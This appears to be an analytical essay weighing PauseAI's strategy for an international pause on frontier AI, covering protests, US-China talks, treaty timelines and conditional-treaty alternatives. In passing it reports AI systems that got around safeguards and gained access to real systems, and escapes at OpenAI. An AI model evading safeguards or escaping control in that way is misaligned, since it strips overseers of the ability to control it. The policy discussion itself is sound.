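| First British protest, 2023 | 2 | Google DeepMind's office | Foot |
| 13 May 2024, before Seoul | About 20 | Science ministry | Gordon |
| 9 February 2025, during the Paris protests | About 20 | Parliament Square | Jones |
| 28 February 2026 | More than 300 | Offices of AI companies | PauseAI |
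| 21 November 2026 | About 1,000 | BBC headquarters to Downing Street | Mills |

Turnout did not grow between the Seoul and Paris summits, and neither of the two large marches was a response to a summit. That suggests the summits were poor occasions for drawing crowds, at least in London. But other things had changed too. PauseAI organised the February march with Pull the Plug, which campaigns against harm from existing AI products, and Assemble, which promotes citizens' assemblies, so some of the 300 may not have come to support a pause. By November, many more people had heard the warning Jacob Coxon gave when he resigned. Foot reports that tens of thousands signed up to the British campaign within days of the warning, and that supporters demonstrated outside Downing Street that same month.

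Mills's *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (2026) says PauseAI considered the November march its largest yet. The marchers demanded a moratorium on advanced AI until developers had verifiable safety measures and the technology was under democratic control. CiudadCCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA* also puts the crowd at close to a thousand and says it called for international regulation. Two weeks later, Pull the Plug followed the same route with the environmental group Extinction Rebellion, and hundreds of marchers demanded state control of AI and limits on data centres.

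In other countries the protests were still small. Around 90 people gathered at the Brandenburg Gate in Berlin on 1 November, the day before the German government's conference on digital policy. They asked Germany to start negotiating a treaty with other European Union members and partners such as Britain. By then the German group had fifteen local branches and had been in contact with more than 100 parliamentary offices since January. Chancellor Friedrich Merz had signed an international declaration on the control of frontier AI in September, so the protesters could ask him to act on a position he had already endorsed, which they could not ask of Sunak in 2023.

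The Paris march between the American and Chinese embassies was planned for 14 November and was to finish at the Trocadéro, where the United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948. L'Agenda Militant Indépendant also announced marches in San Francisco, New York and Washington on the same day. Boero and L'Agenda both wrote before the event, so their accounts describe the plan but not the turnout.

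The next summit is due in Geneva in June 2027. The participants at Bletchley intended to meet every six months, but the gaps between summits have grown from about seven months to nine and then twelve, and the gap before Geneva will be about sixteen. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, developers will by then need about an eleventh of the computation they needed at the time of the New Delhi summit to train an equally capable model. If it improves threefold a year, the low end of the estimates in *The Closing Window*, they will need about a quarter.

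## Whether the strategy can work

In 2026 much of the diplomacy on frontier AI took place outside the AI summits, at the United Nations, in Washington and in Shenzhen. The American and Chinese presidents took part, so these talks are a harder test of PauseAI's strategy than the summit declarations.

### Would the United States and China sign?

The usual objection is that China will race whatever anyone else does, so an American pause would hand it the lead. Da Rui and Fournes acknowledge that a reported Chinese plan to spend $295 billion on a network of data centres supports this objection. But they think the race is partly a self-fulfilling prophecy. In their view, American hawks use the prospect of China winning to excuse unchecked development at home, which gives Beijing a reason to speed up. Da Rui and Fournes also cite evidence that China is concerned about AI risk. The Communist Party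 called in 2024 for oversight systems to keep AI safe, Chinese officials added loss of control to the risks in their AI safety framework in 2025, and senior scientists such as Andrew Yao have signed international statements on existential risk.

This shows that Chinese officials know about the danger, but it doesn't show that they would stop a Chinese company from training a model. Beijing may also have a selfish reason to sign, because if Chinese companies are behind, a pause would keep American companies from getting further ahead. American negotiators are presumably aware of this.

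The open refusals in 2026 came from Washington. Trump told the United Nations in September that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI (Aguirre, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, 2026). Two days later, Xi urged safeguards at the White House while Trump resisted curbs (The Business Times, *'Under human control'*, 2026). The two did agree to set up a channel for AI safety and, the White House said, to call the technology "super intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

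Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details (Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026)). He also warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted the technology to stay under human control (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, gave one specific point of agreement, that humans should be involved in military AI decisions (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Neither side has explained how that would work (Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026)), and neither government has published a text on a pause.

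A rule about military decisions covers how armies use AI, so both countries could follow it while training larger models as fast as they liked. The safety channel is more useful to PauseAI, because a treaty would need officials who are used to exchanging accident reports. The channel is also a change from the summer, when Brookings (2026) saw a widening divide between the two countries.

PauseAI wants the United States and China in the treaty without giving either a veto. Either could still refuse to join, so other countries would have to penalize staying out. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, suggests that every country shut out companies that fail basic safety requirements. Europe could close a large market to them, and the Netherlands could withhold ASML's chipmaking machines. But the United States could retaliate, possibly by blocking exports of the light sources that ASML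 makes in San Diego for its most advanced machines. PauseAI's strategy would look much more promising if either the United States or China published a limit on something its own companies want to build.

### Can pressure from Europe or Australia move them?

One commenter on da Rui and Fournes's post thought PauseAI's strategy was close to the best available, but had not donated because the group does not operate in the United States or China. The commenter guessed that a push from American policymakers is three times as likely to get a treaty through as a push from Australian ones, but said they had no evidence for the number.

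Even if the guess is right, campaigning in Australia would still be more effective if the same effort shifted politicians' positions there more than three times as much. That is possible, because politicians are easier to meet in places where few people ask. A volunteer in Tasmania got a meeting with an MP by sending a single letter, and the German group has briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag. But meetings in Hobart or Berlin are far removed from decisions in Washington, and the true penalty could be much larger than a factor of three.

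An Australian volunteer replied that his country has good relations with the United States and trades heavily with China, so it has some influence on both. He first gave a pause treaty a 15% chance and has since raised his estimate, though it is still far below 50%. Another commenter argued that countries outside the rivalry can propose things that neither power would see as surrender, and named Indonesia, Vietnam and Singapore.

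On 21 September, leaders of more than 20 countries called for international AI safeguards, but they did not mention a treaty or a pause. In the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the leaders ask companies to adopt safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release, and ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also want members of the United Nations to "explore creating an international institution" that could verify compliance and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026), an AFP report, says that they urged "binding safety measures", but the text is weaker than that and does not include the word "binding".

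The call's 22 signatories at launch came from 20 countries and the European Commission. The countries included Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya and Singapore, but not the United States, China, Britain or France. The Dutch prime minister also signed, though the text leaves out chips, over which his government has real power. As PauseAI Deutschland points out, Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, has gone further than the call and proposed an international AI authority modelled on the IAEA. PauseAI proposes a similar agency.

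Seven weeks later nine governments, including Britain, France and Japan, signed a declaration in Paris with nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), as published by the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, commits the developers to build in ways of shutting their models down, even during training. This would make a pause easier to carry out, but none of the signatories promised to pause. Google, Meta and the Chinese developers did not sign.

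The next attempt is British. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered his country as an "honest broker" in September (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that he would seek a "Manchester Compact" while Britain chairs the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists its four guardrails:

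- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Britain is therefore acting as the kind of convening government PauseAI wanted, but for an agreement without a pause. Burnham has put that agreement ahead of a domestic AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, thinks Britain can lead but needs the United States and China to join. Enikos, relaying a Politico story in *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), expects American reservations, Chinese ambitions and a tight timetable to make agreement very hard. Both countries belong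 to the G20, which decides by consensus, so either could block the compact. If they accept a British draft, the Australian volunteer's argument will look much stronger than it does now.

### Is public pressure what moves governments?

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). No visible public campaign had asked for this. A commenter from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, cited the case against da Rui and Fournes's argument, and suspected that anyone in the field with White House contacts has more leverage than a movement.

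Both models were available again on 1 July, after 19 days, under the same president. That fits Fournes's reply that one executive can undo what another did. But the government may never have meant the order to last, and the case is not evidence that a ban with public support would have lasted longer. Fournes also said that a push at the top has more effect if it succeeds, but that the industry has already put far more money and access into influencing the few people there, which is a reason to work lower down.

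That autumn's diplomacy gives his view limited support. In their September call, the leaders cited AI systems that had got around safeguards and gained access to real systems, along with warnings from scientists and executives. Burnham spoke after a briefing from Britain's AI Security Institute and conversations with Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis. But he also spoke nine days after about a thousand people marched to Downing Street. Politicians rarely credit protesters for a change of policy, and nobody outside the government can tell how much each of these influenced him.

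Some of PauseAI's own experience favours persuading insiders. After its conference at the European Parliament, Brando Benifei, who had helped to steer the EU's AI Act through the parliament, suggested conditional restrictions on development above certain capability levels. Eight members had attended, and no crowd was involved. Other experience favours public pressure. At an Australian volunteer's first meeting with an MP's staff, they told him that no constituent had ever raised AI with them, although surveys showed that most Australians were worried. MPs can easily ignore worries that constituents don't raise with them. The CeSIA commenter thinks polls could make legislators and candidates aware of some of this worry without a movement, though officials in the administration may care less.

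PauseAI would have much better evidence if an MP lost a seat over AI, or if a law its supporters fought for survived a determined lobbying campaign.

### Is there time?

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Treaties rarely come into force that quickly. The table shows how long four of them took from the start of talks to entry into force, and when a pause treaty would come into force at the same pace if talks began in January 2027.

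| Treaty | From first talks to entry into force | Same pace from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | December 1986 to January 1989 | Early 2029 |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | October 1958 to October 1963 | End of 2031 |
| Stockholm Convention | June 1998 to May 2004 | Late 2032 |
| START | June 1982 to December 1994 | Mid-2039 |

Even the fastest agreement would come too late for the forecast, and no government has scheduled talks on a pause. In *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), the Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to agree on firm limits for AI by the end of 2026, which they had not done by early December.

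PauseAI is counting on a sudden political opportunity, and the Partial Test Ban Treaty shows how much that can speed up negotiations. After years of stalemate, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain settled the text in under two weeks in July 1963, nine months after the Cuban missile crisis. They did so by leaving out underground tests, because they could not agree on inspections. A pause treaty written in a hurry might have to cover only large data centres visible to satellites and leave hidden chips for later.

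Governments could also suspend AI training first and write the treaty afterwards. The three nuclear powers suspended nuclear testing as talks began in 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in 1961. A suspension of AI training could begin within days, as the June order did, but it would be just as easy to end.

The movement may not be ready. In mid-2026, Fournes wrote that he was more than 80% confident PauseAI could build a large and effective movement in under two years, or by mid-2028, if it had ten times its resources. At the time, the group had money only until October. He and da Rui agree that delay makes everything harder, because governments are building AI into public services and defence and will find it more difficult to act against their suppliers.

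The forecasts could be wrong. Before November, even the AI Futures author who expected such AI researchers soonest gave only a 50% chance of their arriving before 2029. That estimate moved a long way in one update and could move back. Automated research might also run into limits before anyone loses control, in which case a treaty in 2029 would still be worth having.

### Is an immediate pause the right demand?

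Scholefield, Martin and Barten propose a conditional treaty that would let developers continue until someone finds a specific reason to stop them. The Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out!* explains that AI safety institutes would examine every model above a computing threshold during development, with at least partial access to its inner workings. If an institute found the risk unacceptable, governments would have to make sure development paused. Cloud companies would have to report how much computing power their customers used. The treaty would require less of governments now, and people would keep the benefits of models that nobody has found dangerous. It also resembles the institution in the leaders' September call, although that institution would only convene states when a model crossed a threshold.

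The conditional treaty depends on good timing. An institute would have to recognise the danger early enough, and its government would have to accept that judgement just when the model looked most valuable. Benjamin Schmidt, who co-leads PauseAI Germany, argues that a later pause might be much harder to carry out, or impossible. PauseAI would put the burden of proof on the developer instead. The two demands would have the same effect if the institutes decided that today's risks were already unacceptable, as they plausibly could after the escapes at OpenAI in the summer.

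Amodei wants to slow development without a general pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, and a government power to block risky training runs. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If a company built such a model twice a year, the waits would total four to six months, which would slow development but not halt it. In September he told the UN Security Council that international agreements should start with narrow rules that every country can support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

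Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) also reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI told the council that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe. Taken literally, that is close to PauseAI's test, except that Altman did not say who would judge the evidence. Staff at several AI companies signed a letter in July asking Washington to support international work on tools for pacing development, but Fortune (2026) points out that they did not ask any company to slow down at the time. Amodei, Altman and their staff know the technology well, but their companies would lose a great deal in a full pause.

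PauseAI still asks for a pause because it thinks a movement needs one simple demand. The commenter from CeSIA shared the goal but thought there were more palatable ways to present it to policymakers, which Fournes was happy to leave to policy organisations. The two approaches might complement each other, as when Benifei heard a case for a pause and suggested conditional limits in response. If politicians often respond like that, a pause could be a good opening demand even if no government ever adopts it. But the word "pause" may also put off governments that would have joined a conditional treaty, and nobody can say how many until some government proposes such a treaty.

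### Could the campaign backfire?

Some critics worry less about PauseAI failing than about others exploiting the political will it creates. One commenter relayed an argument from a private group chat that better organised interests could exploit any movement large enough to frighten politicians. The AI companies might use it to get rules that protect them from competitors or leave China alone in the lead. The example given was the Interstate Commerce Commission, which the United States set up in 1887 to regulate the railways and which the railways later captured. Another commenter replied that any regulator can be captured, whether or not a movement demanded it, so this would be an argument against regulating AI at all.

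David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, has already called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to *AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026).

PauseAI's main protection is the precision of its demand, because supporters can tell whether a proposal would stop training. Every national group also adopts the same charter and code of conduct, and passes important press requests to the central organisation. When da Rui and Fournes wrote, the central organisation was still taking control of the groups' websites and social media accounts. Da Rui and Fournes describe nonviolence as an absolute rule, and promise that PauseAI will publicly dissociate itself from anyone who advocates violence.

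Few of these safeguards have faced serious pressure. In one small case, a volunteer proposed ethical investment guidelines that accounted for catastrophic risk, and within minutes a member from another country who had worked on climate campaigns warned that companies could use them for greenwashing. There are also signs of drift. A director of PauseAI Australia estimates that about half the people who join care much less about extinction than about other harms from AI. Da Rui and Fournes write that people who joined the London march in February because of present harms "converged on the pause ask of their own accord". A commenter who was there saw no such convergence, and says that the organisers had agreed on the demand beforehand and that PauseAI's speaker never mentioned extinction. The federation's controls may not apply to PauseAI US, which campaigns in the country where capture would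 do the most damage.

The other danger is a pause in the West alone. PauseAI says it never asks for a unilateral pause, and it plans to build up its presence in Asia to show that people there want a treaty too. But its national groups lobby national parliaments, where a national law is the easiest thing to win. PauseAI Deutschland notes that the British House of Commons has a cross-party bill to ban superintelligence and that the Bundestag has nothing comparable. A British ban would affect London-based Google DeepMind, but Google could move the work to California, so the ban would do little to help or harm safety. An American ban without a Chinese one would matter far more, and PauseAI would then have to decide whether to oppose a pause that its own supporters had helped to win.
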